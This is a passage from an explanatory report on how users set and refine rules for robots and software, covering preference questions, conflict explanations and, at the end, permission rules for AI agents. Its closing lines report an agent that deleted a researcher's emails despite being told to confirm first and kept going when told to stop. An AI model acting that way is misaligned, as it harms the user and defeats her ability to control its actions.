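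One way to get fresh cases is to let a rule run for a while without acting. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends this for new rules that limit what AI agents may do: log what each rule would have flagged, and check it on a representative sample of stored activity before enforcing it. The paper also warns that rules which look reasonable alone can block too much together. In its scheme, each rule gives a step in the agent's work a score $\pi_j$ between 0 and 1, and the scores combine as

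$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j).$$

If three rules each give a step a score of 0.3, the combined score is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 0.66. A system that intervenes above 0.5 would stop the step, although no single rule would have. As with the manager's bans on X and Y, the user has to test all the rules together.

Neither replay nor a silent trial shows how people will react to the rule, because nobody has yet felt its effects. Once a filter starts removing posts, some users will misspell or abbreviate the banned words. In the example of 10,000 posts, suppose users misspell the banned words in half of the 80 unwanted posts that the rule caught, and all other posts stay the same. The rule now catches 40 unwanted posts and still removes 198 harmless ones, so 83% of its removals are wrong, up from 71% in the replay. The reaction could also help, for instance if some users stop posting insults.

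Researchers have started to simulate such communities with language models as the users. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) uses one of these simulations to study the effects of moderation, and holds that the simulated posts should be about as toxic overall as posts in a real data set. That is a sensible minimum, but even if toxicity matched exactly, simulated users could behave differently from real ones after a moderator deletes their posts. To test for this, researchers would need records of how real users behaved before and after a rule took effect.

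## Showing users an alternative that breaks a rule and asking which they prefer

Replay can show the manager that banning the robot from X and Y adds 90 seconds to a delivery. She still has to decide whether to accept the delay and, if not, which ban to loosen. Software can help by showing her a route that obeys her rules beside a faster one that breaks some of them, and asking which she prefers. In the second Waterloo study, Wilde and colleagues asked each participant up to 20 such questions about the rules they had just drawn.

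### What a choice reveals about a rule

The software uses the choices to estimate each rule's weight, which is how much time the robot would have to save for the user to let it break the rule. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) uses comparisons because people find it hard to say how a system should balance several aims, but easier to choose between two finished solutions. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025), the user instead states in advance how bad each change to a task would be. If a shopping robot can't get everything at the supermarket, buying the bread at a local bakery carries a penalty of 5, and leaving out the ice cream a penalty of 12. Few people could say whether going without ice cream is 2.4 times as bad as a trip to the bakery.

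In the Waterloo method, the total cost of a route $P$ is its travel time plus the weights of the rules it breaks:

$$C(P) = t(P) + \sum_k \phi_k(P)\, w_k$$

Here $t(P)$ is the travel time, $w_k$ is the weight of rule $k$, and $\phi_k(P)$ is how many steps of the route break that rule, so a long crossing of a zone counts for more than a short one. If the user prefers $P$ to another route $Q$, the software assumes that $P$ has the lower total, or at least no higher one. Rearranging gives

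$$\sum_k \big(\phi_k(P) - \phi_k(Q)\big)\, w_k \;\le\; t(Q) - t(P).$$

The software knows everything in this line except the weights, so each choice gives it one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy.

To compare the manager's four routes, the software has to learn only two weights, $w_X$ and $w_Y$, for her bans on crossing areas X and Y. Counting each crossing of an area once, the totals are $60 + w_X + w_Y$ for the route through both areas, $80 + w_Y$ for the one through Y, $85 + w_X$ for the one through X, and 150 for the one that avoids both. The software starts with weights so high that the robot takes the 150-second route. Suppose the manager then makes three choices.

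| The two routes | She prefers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 150 s avoiding both, or 80 s through Y | 80 s | $w_Y \le 70$ |
| 80 s through Y, or 60 s through both | 80 s | $w_X \ge 20$ |
| 80 s through Y, or 85 s through X | 80 s | $w_Y \le w_X + 5$ |

The route through Y now has the lowest total, or ties for it, under every pair of weights that fits her answers. No further question about this trip could change the route, so the software stops asking. Her answers still don't determine either weight. She might accept a delay of up to 20 seconds to keep the robot out of X and none to keep it out of Y, or up to 300 seconds for X and 70 for Y. Wilde and colleagues call two sets of weights equivalent if they lead to the same route, and the questions end when all the remaining weights are equivalent.

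The software in the study would have asked a different question first. To find an alternative, it looks for weights that make the rules matter as little as the user's answers allow. Before her first answer, those weights can be zero, so it would have offered the 60-second route through both areas. If X is worth 40 seconds to her and Y 30, she would accept that route over the 150-second one, because its total is 130 seconds (60 + 40 + 30). She could then choose the 80-second route over both the 60-second and 85-second ones, so three answers would again be enough.

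The questions about a trip must eventually end, because any map has a finite number of routes and each answer rules out at least one that could have been the best. But the number of possible best routes can grow exponentially with the number of rules, so the study needed a limit of 20 questions.

### Choosing the next question

When there are many trips to ask about, the software compares the robot's current route for each trip with one alternative, then asks the user about the trip where the alternative would save the most time. If one alternative would save 90 seconds on the way to the front desk and another would save 25 seconds on the way to the charger, it asks about the front desk. To limit computing time, the software in the study considered only five randomly chosen trips before each question. The two routes tend to be very different in early questions and more similar in later ones.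 The route the user prefers becomes the current one, and the robot can use it while she answers more questions.

The manager's answers also affect trips that the software never asks about, because each rule has the same weight everywhere. She has shown that keeping the robot out of Y is worth at most 70 seconds to her. If crossing Y would save 80 seconds on another trip, the robot will cross it. If crossing would save only 60, her answers don't settle whether it should, and the robot stays out because, once the questions are over, the software uses the highest weights that fit her answers.

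This saves a lot of questions, but it assumes the manager minds the robot entering Y equally on every trip. If the other trip is at lunchtime, when Y is full of people, she might want the robot to stay out even if that adds 80 seconds, and the software would have changed a route she never saw.

Each road that the user draws carries a reward for driving along it and a penalty for driving the wrong way. The method therefore doesn't guarantee faster trips, because an alternative can be slower than the route it replaces and still suit the user better.

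Anyone copying the method should also check how it chooses the final weights for these rewards. The paper's formula picks the weights with the largest sum, but rewards count as negative weights, so taken literally it would shrink every road's reward as far as the answers allow. Some trips might then get faster without anybody having chosen that. This may just be loose notation, since the paper also calls the starting weights "maximum", and those make the robot follow the roads as much as possible.

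### What participants accepted

The floor plan in the study came from a real industrial site, with loading docks, storage, an assembly line and a busy pedestrian area. For each question, the screen showed both routes on the map, their travel times, and the zones, speed limits and one-way roads that each route violated.

Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative. Participants chose the alternative in 44% of the questions, and they preferred one to the original route at least once on 62% of the trips they were asked about. The mean time ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.55, which means the questions removed about a third of the delay, but the rules still made trips take 55% longer than they would have without any rules. Participants may have wanted some of the remaining delay, but 20 questions were also too few to settle their preferences for every trip.

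In exchange, the robot became somewhat less predictable. The original rules had lowered the map's entropy by 12% compared with having no rules, and after the questions the reduction was 9%. This is expected because the method starts with the strictest weights and can only relax them.

People who had written more rules accepted alternatives on a larger share of their trips (correlation 0.51). Wilde and colleagues take the acceptances as strong evidence that users don't realise how their rules affect the robot's performance, and the correlation as a sign that the problem is worse for people with many rules. But more rules also tend to mean longer detours, so someone with 38 rules would be offered larger savings even if she had foreseen every detour.

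The 21 novices and the 10 people who had used the system before accepted alternatives at nearly the same rate. The questions shortened the novices' trips more, because some novices had started with much slower rules. The two groups ended up with similar time ratios. Wilde and colleagues conclude that the repeat users understood the effects of their rules better. They also report that the correlation between writing more rules and accepting more alternatives disappeared among repeat users. With only ten people, a correlation as high as 0.6 could fail to reach significance, so this result isn't strong evidence that the groups differed.

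The delay had fallen by a third, but participants' average ratings of their own specifications had hardly changed. Almost half the participants said they would have liked to edit their rules while answering the questions, which the software didn't allow. Someone who realises from a comparison that she drew a zone too wide can only keep choosing between routes until the software gives the whole zone a lower weight. The robot may then cross the part she cared about as well as the part she drew by mistake.

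### How much of the gain came from the questions

The study had no control group. Everyone answered the same kind of question, so we can't tell from the results whether a simpler form of feedback would have worked as well. In each question, participants saw how long each route took and made a choice. A second group could have seen the same travel times and changed their own rules by hand. If that group's trips had sped up just as much, the information would have been enough without the learning algorithm.

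Part of the original delay also came from the software, which at first treated the rules as hard constraints even though the study's instructions had described them as guidance. Someone who accepted a shorter route may therefore have been correcting how the software applied her rule rather than changing her mind. A moderate default penalty might have removed much of this delay without asking users anything, as a penalty of 30 seconds per area did on the manager's four routes.

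The measure of success also favours the method, because the software picks questions for the time they could save and the main result is how much time they saved. A participant who answered by tossing a coin would have accepted the alternative in about half of the questions, and almost certainly in at least one. Her robot would probably have got faster as well, since it started on routes that obeyed every rule. Nothing suggests that participants answered at random, but the acceptance rate and the fall in the time ratio wouldn't look very different if they had. These results show that the software found shorter routes and that people agreed to many of them, but not whether the new specifications were better by participants' own standards.

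Wilde and colleagues also report that the people with the slowest rules gained the most, and support this with a correlation of −0.88 between a participant's initial time ratio and the change in it. The figure looks impressive but adds little. The change is the final ratio minus the initial one, so it already contains the initial ratio. If $s_1$ is the standard deviation of the initial ratios and $s_2$ that of the final ones, and $s_2$ is smaller, the correlation must have a size of at least

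$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{s_2^2}{s_1^2}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{0.22^2}{0.43^2}} \approx 0.86,$$

whatever happened to each participant. It would have been about −0.89 if the final ratios had been completely unrelated to the initial ones. The fall in the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.22 already shows that the slowest specifications moved closer to the rest. That is a useful result for someone who has to deploy a tool, because very slow specifications do the most harm, but the correlation doesn't make it any stronger.

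The participants were also an unusual group. Twenty-four of the 31 came from the university's engineering faculty, and six had some background in robot motion or urban planning. Engineers might draw better rules than other people, which would leave less to correct. They might also care more about travel time, which the screen showed for every route, and so accept more alternatives than staff who have to share the corridors with the robot.

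### Mistaken and contradictory answers

Four participants gave answers that no set of weights could satisfy. They may have made mistakes, or they may have minded a zone more on some trips than on others. Other participants may have been inconsistent too, because the method misses most inconsistency. It can detect a contradiction only by combining answers about different trips. When the questions concern a single trip, the current route and the alternative would each be best under some weights that fit the user's earlier answers. Either choice therefore leaves at least one possible set of weights, so even random answers would look consistent.

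A single mistaken click can also have a lasting effect. Suppose the manager means to choose the 80-second route but clicks on the 150-second one. The software infers that keeping the robot out of Y is worth at least 70 seconds to her. The 80-second route can then never rank above the 150-second one, so the software will not offer it again for this trip.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, describe a version that tolerates wrong answers. It assumes that the user has some probability $p$, above one half, of choosing the route she prefers, and it gives each possible best route a probability instead of crossing routes off. After each answer, the software multiplies a route's probability by $p$ if the route could be best only when the answer is right, by $1 - p$ if it could be best only when the answer is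 wrong, and by one half if it could be best in either case. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

For example, take $p = 0.9$, equal starting probabilities and the same three choices as before.

| Route | Start | After 80 s over 150 s | After 80 s over 60 s | After 80 s over 85 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s through both | 25% | 38% | 7% | 5% |
| 80 s through Y | 25% | 38% | 65% | 86% |
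| 85 s through X | 25% | 21% | 20% | 3% |
| 150 s avoiding both | 25% | 4% | 7% | 5% |

By now the original method would give the 80-second route a probability of 100%, but this one gives it 86%. If the manager misclicks on the first question, the route's probability drops to about 6%, but it can recover because the software may repeat the question.

Software that allows for mistaken answers has to ask more questions. Wilde, Kulić and Smith tested the model on rules that real people had drawn for an industrial site, but a program answered the questions, and each trial covered only one trip. In one experiment, with about a tenth of the answers wrong, the software identified the right route within 30 questions in 70% of trials. An older method, which picks questions to narrow the range of possible weights as quickly as possible, did so in 40%. In another experiment, with a fifth of the answers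 wrong, the figures were 42% and 20%. Twenty questions spread over all of a building's trips, as in the human study, would leave much more unsettled.

The model also treats every error as equally likely, whether the two routes are nearly tied or far apart. Defresne and colleagues use a formula in which close choices are less reliable. In the manager's terms, the probability that she picks $P$ over $Q$ is

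$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(C(Q) - C(P))}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sensitive she is to the difference. With $\beta = 0.1$ per second, she picks the better route 62% of the time when the totals differ by 5 seconds, and 99% of the time when they differ by 50. The software looks for the weights that make all her answers together as likely as possible, so a contradiction makes the estimate less certain but doesn't leave it empty. Users can also say that they don't mind which solution they get, and the software then moves on to another pair.

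Defresne and colleagues prepare a large pool of solutions beforehand and draw the pairs from it, so users don't have to wait while a solver works out the next question. On two tasks, configuring a computer and planning a delivery round, their method needed fewer questions than earlier methods of this kind and chose them orders of magnitude faster.

Another way to avoid near ties is to ask about routes that differ a great deal by the user's own standards. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) choose questions by the largest regret instead of the largest time saving. Regret is the total penalty of the route the robot would take divided by that of the best route, both calculated with weights the user might have. Suppose the robot can cross the break corridor in 100 seconds or go round it in 105. A method based on time savings will hardly ever ask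 about this trip, because crossing saves only 5 seconds. But if the manager minds the crossing as much as 95 seconds of delay and the robot crosses anyway, the total penalty is 195 when it could have been 105, a regret of 1.86. Unlike time saved, regret counts unwanted crossings as well as needless detours.

The regret method learned faster than a competing one, and its questions were easier to answer, but only simulated users answered them. In the paper's driving example, 3,000 randomly chosen sets of weights led to only a few clearly different levels of route quality. A developer who tests such a system by checking how close the learned weights are to the true ones may therefore worry about errors that never change the robot's behaviour, or overlook a small error that does.

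### When neither route is acceptable

Some participants in the Waterloo study were frustrated at having to choose between two routes that each contained something they didn't want. Others would have let the robot break a minor rule, but rejected an alternative because it broke a major one too. On the manager's map, if she prefers the 150-second route to the 60-second route through both areas, her choice shows only that $w_X + w_Y$ is at least 90, not which area she cares about. Wilde and colleagues suggest asking users which feature decided their choice, or letting them mark the bad stretch of a route, but both would make the questions more complicated.

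Later work lets users do more than choose between two routes. Wilde's thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, adds a method in which the user corrects the robot's route herself. In simulations, the method could adapt to preferences about parts of the building that nobody had marked as zones. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that lets people say what they want changed in ordinary language. The system turns the remark into a readable rule for the current situation, then into weights for factors such as speed and distance from people. Users can give reasons this way, which they can't do by choosing between two routes, but the system has to interpret what they say, with the same risks as for any rule in plain language.

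A user may also be unable to rank two outcomes. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that pollinates a garden. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower. If it can't, she has no view on whether pollinating only the tulips is better or worse than pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids. A single total for each outcome can't represent this, because either one total would be larger or the two would be equal, and equal totals would mean that she'd be just as happy with either outcome.

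Rahmani and Fu therefore accept "incomparable" as an answer and learn a partial ranking. This makes the computation much harder. Even deciding whether a model of a given size fits the answers is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The simpler lesson for tool builders is to offer a "can't compare" button and not record it as a tie. Defresne and colleagues' software does combine the two, but it learns nothing from either answer and asks a new question.

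### Compromises the software never shows

Choosing routes by a weighted sum also limits which ones the user sees. Suppose the robot has three routes, and the manager cares about travel time and time spent in the break corridor.

| Travel time | Time in the corridor |
|---|---|
| 60 s | 40 s |
| 95 s | 20 s |
| 120 s | 0 s |

She might well like the 95-second route, which halves the time in the corridor and is still 25 seconds faster than staying out of it. But no weight makes this route the best. If each second in the corridor counts as $w$ seconds of delay, the 95-second route is better than the 60-second one only when $w$ is above 1.75, and better than the 120-second one only when $w$ is below 1.25. The Waterloo method chooses weights and plans the best route for each, so it would never offer her the 95-second route. She would choose between the two extremes, and her answers wouldn't show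 that she wanted something in between.

*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same university and has Smith as a co-author, studies a way round this. The planner scores each route by the largest of its weighted times, rather than their sum, and picks the route with the lowest score. If the manager gives travel time a weight of 1 and corridor time a weight of 4, the three routes score 160, 95 and 120, so the robot takes the 95-second route. With suitable weights, this method can select every route that no other route beats on one measure while at least matching it on the rest.

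Finding the best route in this way is slow to compute because the problem is NP-hard on a map made of discrete steps, whereas planning with a weighted sum is quick. Kalavadia and colleagues start with a complete route, repeatedly replace a stretch of it with one planned by ordinary weighted sums, and keep the best result. In simulations, this produced routes of similar quality to those from existing planners of the same type, 10 to 100 times faster.

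Their planner takes the weights as given, so someone would still have to learn them from users. The weights would also be harder to explain. In the Waterloo method, a weight of 70 means that the manager would let the rule be broken to save more than 70 seconds. Under the new method, a corridor weight of 4 means that four seconds of travel matter as much as one second in the corridor, but only when the two weighted times are close enough that either could be the larger. A tool could instead keep the sum and add a few in-between routes to the questions. If users often chose those routes, the developer would know that the sum didn't fully capture their preferences.

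### Keeping safety rules out of the questions

The method treats every rule as something the user might give up to save enough time. That was true of the manager's ban on Y, but it shouldn't be true of a rule that keeps the robot away from unguarded edges. The screen shows travel time in seconds but not the risk of an accident, so a user who can't judge the danger may accept a faster route past the edge. The software will then lower the rule's weight and may use the new weight on other trips. Wilde and colleagues exclude mandatory rules, such as safety regulations, from the rules that users might relax, so someone has to identify the mandatory rules before the tool shows users any alternatives.

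Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, build this separation into how they score routes. Each requirement has a margin that is positive if the robot meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The software multiplies each margin by a positive weight learned from the user's choices. When all the requirements must hold, a route's score is its smallest weighted margin.

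Suppose the robot must stay at least 2 metres from a working forklift and arrive within 120 seconds. One route keeps 2.5 metres away and takes 110 seconds. Both margins are positive, so its score is positive under any weights. Another route comes within 1.5 metres and takes 60 seconds. Its distance margin is −0.5, which stays negative when multiplied by any positive weight, so its score is always negative. The software will rank this faster route lower however often the user picks it. Her choices affect only the order among safe routes and the order among unsafe ones.

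In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the method in a pilot study with people, using simulated driving past a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. The method captured participants' preferences about as well as existing methods, and performed better than them when safety was also taken into account. The 2025 version can also learn from rankings and demonstrations, and it finds the weights that agree with as many of the user's choices as possible, which the earlier version couldn't guarantee.

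This approach doesn't suit the manager's ban on Y. If she wrote that ban into the formula as a requirement, the software would rank every route through Y below every route that met all the requirements, and she could never trade the ban for a faster delivery. Her tool would need to use this approach for rules she might give up and requirements for rules she must keep. She or someone responsible for safety would have to sort the rules first, and a mistake would either put people at risk or cause a delay that she couldn't remove by answering the tool's questions.

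## Explaining which rules conflict and what loosening each would gain

The software can use pairwise questions to infer how much each rule matters to the manager from the routes she picks. It could instead show her which of her rules conflict and what she would gain by loosening each one, then let her decide what to change.

### Finding the rules that clash

Suppose the manager has banned the robot from areas X and Y, and now adds a rule that every delivery must arrive within 100 seconds. None of her four routes satisfies all three rules. The 60-second route crosses both areas, the 80-second route crosses Y, the 85-second route crosses X, and the route that avoids both takes 150 seconds. But the robot can follow any two of the rules. The three rules form a minimal conflict, which is a set of rules that can't all be satisfied together but can be if any one of them is dropped.

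A simple algorithm finds such a conflict. It starts with all the rules, leaves one out and checks whether the robot now has a route. If there is still no route, the remaining rules still conflict, so the algorithm discards the one it left out. If there is a route, the algorithm puts the rule back. It repeats this for each remaining rule. For example, suppose the manager has also banned the canteen, which none of the four routes enters. Lifting that ban doesn't open a route, so the algorithm discards it.

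| Rule left out | Rules still in force | Best route | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry to the canteen | X, Y, deadline | None | Discards the rule |
| No entry to X | Y, deadline | 85 s | Puts it back |
| No entry to Y | X, deadline | 80 s | Puts it back |
| Arrive within 100 s | X, Y | 150 s | Puts it back |

The algorithm needs only one pass through the list, or twenty searches for twenty rules, because dropping a rule never removes a route. If the robot has a route without the ban on X, it will still have one after the algorithm discards other rules, so the algorithm doesn't need to test that ban again.

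The last three rows also list the manager's options. She can lift the ban on X and get an 85-second delivery, lift the ban on Y and get an 80-second one, or keep both bans and extend the deadline to 150 seconds. A tool can use the same method when her rules allow a delivery but make it slow. If she has only the two bans and asks why a delivery can't arrive within 100 seconds, the tool can temporarily add that deadline and show her the conflict.

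Several conflicts may exist at once. With a deadline of 70 seconds, only the 60-second route is fast enough, so each ban conflicts with the deadline by itself. The algorithm reports only one of these conflicts. If it tests the ban on X first, it discards that ban and reports that the ban on Y conflicts with the deadline. When the manager lifts the ban on Y, the robot still has no route because the ban on X also conflicts with the deadline.

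To avoid this, the tool can look for a set of rules whose removal makes the rest workable, where putting any one of them back would cause a conflict again. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set a minimal correction. It has to include at least one rule from every minimal conflict. For the 70-second deadline, the manager can either give up the deadline or lift both bans.

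### Whether people choose better with explanations

Planning researchers have built tools that answer questions such as "Why can't I go shopping before sports?" by listing what the user would have to give up, for example taking a child to music school. They call this a plan-space explanation because it is true of every possible plan, not only the one shown. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) presented an early tool, and Eifler, Brandao and colleagues ran a large test of the approach in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022).

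Each of the three planning tasks had 100 participants, recruited online. Participants chose which goals to pursue, knowing they couldn't achieve them all. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. Half could ask the tool why a goal was missing from the plan or why no plan existed. The other half could only try different combinations of goals.

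| Task | Goals | Minimal conflicts | Lead of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Delivering packages by truck | 15 | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes onwards |
| Planning for a Mars rover | 14 | 102 | Not significant |

Explanations therefore led to better choices in two of the three tasks, as measured by the point values participants were given. But because those values were fixed, a computer could have found the best set of goals from them alone, so the study can't show whether explanations help people decide what they want.

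The comparison may also have favoured explanations. Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, and they report a dropout rate of 25% among first-time users. They couldn't apply the same filter to the other group, which had no option to ask questions. If the people they removed were also the least engaged, part of the explanation group's lead came from removing them.

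Participants rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks, even though those who had them didn't score significantly better in the rover task. A tool builder who collected only ratings would have concluded that the explanations worked equally well in all three.

About 14% of the suggestions from participants without explanations were questions about how the planning world worked, such as whether a guitar could stay at the music lesson. A list of conflicts wouldn't contain the answers. The manager might similarly ask why the robot doesn't take the service lift. If nobody has added the lift to the robot's map, she could solve her problem without giving up any rule.

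Schmalz, Groß and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations*, tested whether a chart would help people more than the text list of conflicts. They gave 30 people the list and another 30 the chart, which showed how many conflicts each goal and each pair of goals was involved in. The chart users didn't score significantly more points, although they rated one type of answer as more helpful than the list users did. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and Schmalz and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't fully understand the chart.

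A third group worked without example plans. Once software has computed all the minimal conflicts, it can check a new selection without planning again, because a selection is workable exactly when it contains no complete conflict. The check took a few seconds, while computing a plan took 25 seconds on average. This group scored lower on one of the three tasks, though the paper is inconsistent about which one. An example plan can help when it happens to achieve goals the user hadn't selected.

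### Showing what each alternative gains and loses

A list of conflicts gives the manager ways to resolve them, but to compare those options she also needs to see what each would improve and what it would make worse.

The useful alternatives lie on the Pareto front, the set of options that can't do better on one aim without doing worse on another. The three routes from the previous section are all on it: 60 seconds of travel with 40 in the break corridor, 95 with 20, and 120 with none. A route that took 100 seconds and spent 25 in the corridor would not be, because the 95-second route is better on both counts. If those are her only two aims, the tool doesn't need to show it to her.

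When there are two aims, the tool could plot the routes on a chart or give her a slider. If the slider sets the most time the robot may spend in the corridor, lowering it from 40 seconds moves the robot first to the 95-second route and then, below 20 seconds, to the 120-second one. If the slider instead sets a weight for time in the corridor, the robot never takes the 95-second route, because no weight makes that route the best.

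*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes software that explains a robot's plan by comparing it with particular alternatives, a method called contrastive explanation. For each aim, the software looks for the best plan that improves that aim by at least a set amount, then shows it beside the robot's own plan and lists what the user would gain and lose by switching. The set amount has to be large enough to matter, or the user will see two nearly identical plans.

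Sukkerd and colleagues showed 99 people three delivery routes each, all proposed by a robot. They gave participants dollar prices for travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and asked whether each route was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw each route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty participants also saw one to three alternatives, with the gains and losses of each.

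The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. The paper's discussion section describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates it. Converting the study's statistical model into probabilities for a typical participant and question gives these figures:

| | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's route was the best | 68% correct | 89% correct |
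| A better route existed | 44% correct | 75% correct |

People who saw alternatives were therefore better at judging the robot's choice, and their confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. But participants in general were wrong more often when a better route existed, and they were about as confident then as when there was no better route.

The task suited this kind of feedback because participants had a price list and a calculator, so they could work out whether any alternative they were shown was cheaper. Participants who weren't shown any had to find alternatives on the map themselves. The manager can't search the map in her head either, so seeing alternatives should help her. But she has no price list, so she would still have to decide how much 20 seconds in the corridor matters.

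### Near misses in product search

Online shoppers often set strict filters, which work like hard rules. *Comparing Techniques for Preference Relaxation*, by Dabrowski and Acton, gives the example of a buyer looking for a car that costs €7,000 to €8,000 and has done 25,000 to 75,000 km. The filter hides an €8,100 car that has done only 11,000 km, though the buyer might well prefer it.

Dabrowski and Acton's method adds only near misses on the Pareto front, because widening the filters for all cars would return too many. In simulated searches of 2,650 car adverts, strict filters returned 51 cars on average, 16% of them on the front. Widened filters returned 230 cars, 24% of them on the front, while the selective method returned 69, with 59% on the front. Good options are therefore often just outside a filter, at least in this market, but the simulation had no real buyers and can't show how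 often people would choose one. Dabrowski and Acton cite Klein's earlier finding that many people pick options with features they had called completely unacceptable, which agrees with the conjoint studies.

A robot tool could do the same with the manager's deadline. If a route that obeyed both bans took 104 seconds, she would probably rather hear about it than be told that no route exists. This works for numerical limits, which the robot can miss by a small amount, but not for bans, because it either enters an area or doesn't.

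Example critiquing goes further by letting the shopper choose which trade-off to explore. The system shows some matching products, and the shopper picks one and marks what she wants to improve and what she would compromise on. The system then shows products that fit. Pu, Chen and Kumar (2008), in *Evaluating product search and recommender systems for E-commerce environments*, compared this with a sortable list. Their 22 participants, from a Swiss university, searched for student flats using both systems, each of which contained 50 flats.

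Participants first chose a favourite flat and then answered four questions about alternatives to it, such as finding one about 100 francs cheaper that was worse in at most two other respects. On average, they got 2.0 of the four wrong with the list and 0.8 wrong with example critiquing. (The paper's summary gives 0.67 against 0.27 errors per task, apparently averaged over three groups of tasks, including the choice of a favourite, which had no wrong answer.) The difference in errors was significant for the two simpler questions but not for the two harder ones, which people answered significantly faster with example critiquing, taking about 48 seconds per question instead of 66.

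Even so, 10 of the 22 preferred the list, and more people felt confident of their answers with the list than with critiquing. Some said the critiquing system, which showed only seven flats at a time, was hiding something from them. When Pu and colleagues let people scroll through all 50 in a small trial, only one person chose a flat from outside the first seven. Users were more confident with a redesigned version that kept the other flats visible in smaller type than they had been with the original. A robot tool could likewise draw the remaining routes faintly on the map behind the two or three it recommends.

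These questions tested whether people could find a specified kind of alternative, not whether they chose a flat they liked better. A follow-up study came closer to testing the latter, and reported that people improved the accuracy of their decisions by up to 57% after working through trade-offs.

### Asking about conflicts in ordinary language

Fouilhé and colleagues put a language model between the user and the planning software. The model turns the user's question into one of a few standard forms, such as "Can this goal be added?" or "What would I have to give up for it?" Separate software computes the conflicts and corrections, and the model puts the result into words.

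They tested this on 131 lay users with a harder version of the parent's afternoon, which had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. One group used the language model, and the other chose questions from a fixed menu and got standard answers. Both had 15 minutes to collect as many of the 27 points as possible.

The language model group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful than the menu group did, but the groups' average scores (20.8 and 20.5 points) did not differ significantly. People who asked more questions tended to score higher in the language model group (a correlation of 0.33), but not in the menu group. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that the conversations help people who use them a lot. It could also mean that more motivated participants both asked more questions and tried harder.

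Lay users in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions, so the final version suggested some. Participants took about 60% of their questions from these suggestions. A popular question was whether they could add any other goal while keeping the ones they had, which saved them from asking about each goal separately.

The small language model in the study, GPT-4.1-mini, interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. In some of the other nine, it answered from the earlier conversation when it should have requested a new calculation. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether the model's summaries matched the computed conflicts, and a small error in a summary could mislead the manager. If the model shortened "the bans on X and Y and the deadline" to "the ban on X and the deadline", the explanation would be false, because the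 80-second route satisfies both of those rules. The tool should therefore show the computed list of rules next to the model's answer.

### When to explain and when to ask

None of these studies compared explanations with pairwise questions, so the choice between them has to depend on what each requires of the user. For the manager's three clashing rules, an explanation is clearly simpler. One message gives her three remedies with their delivery times, and she can choose one for reasons not recorded in the software, such as a promise to the staff who work in X. An explanation also lets her change the rule itself, which almost half of the participants in the second Waterloo study wanted to do and couldn't.

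Lifting a rule can allow more than the manager intended, though. If she lifts the ban on Y to speed up deliveries to the front desk, the robot may also cross Y on trips where this saves only two seconds. With a weight learned from pairwise questions, it would cross only when the saving was large enough. A tool that explains conflicts can reduce this problem by suggesting narrower changes, such as lifting the ban only for trips to the front desk. Pairwise questions work better when there are many small trade-offs across many trips, or when the manager can recognise a route she likes but can't say which rule she would give up for it.

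Explanations also become harder to use as conflicts multiply, and the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of rules. In theory, 19 goals could have as many as 92,378 minimal conflicts. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning tool that presents conflicts one at a time for the user to resolve, and notes that the number of combinations the tool has to search grows very quickly. In Eifler and colleagues' study, explanations helped when there were 25 or 37 conflicts, but not significantly when there were 102. The rover task, which had 102 conflicts, was also more complicated in other ways, so the study doesn't establish a limit between 37 and 102.

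One minimal correction is enough to make the manager's rules workable, so a tool doesn't need to show her every conflict. It can show her the two or three corrections that change the fewest rules or save the most time. If the same conflict blocks 12 of the building's 56 trips, the tool can show it once with that count.

The tool should also let her lock rules she must not give up, as Fouilhé and colleagues' software lets users lock goals. It can then look for corrections that keep every locked rule in force. If she locked the ban on Y as a safety requirement, the tool would list only lifting the ban on X or extending the deadline.

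## Rules for language-model agents: permissions and instruction files

When the manager closes a corridor, the route planner always keeps the robot out, and software can calculate how much longer each trip takes. Suppose she also has an AI agent, a program in which a language model reads her email, orders supplies and books repairs. She can tell it "Don't buy anything I haven't asked for", but that rule is one sentence among everything the model reads, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it.

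The agent may ignore the rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

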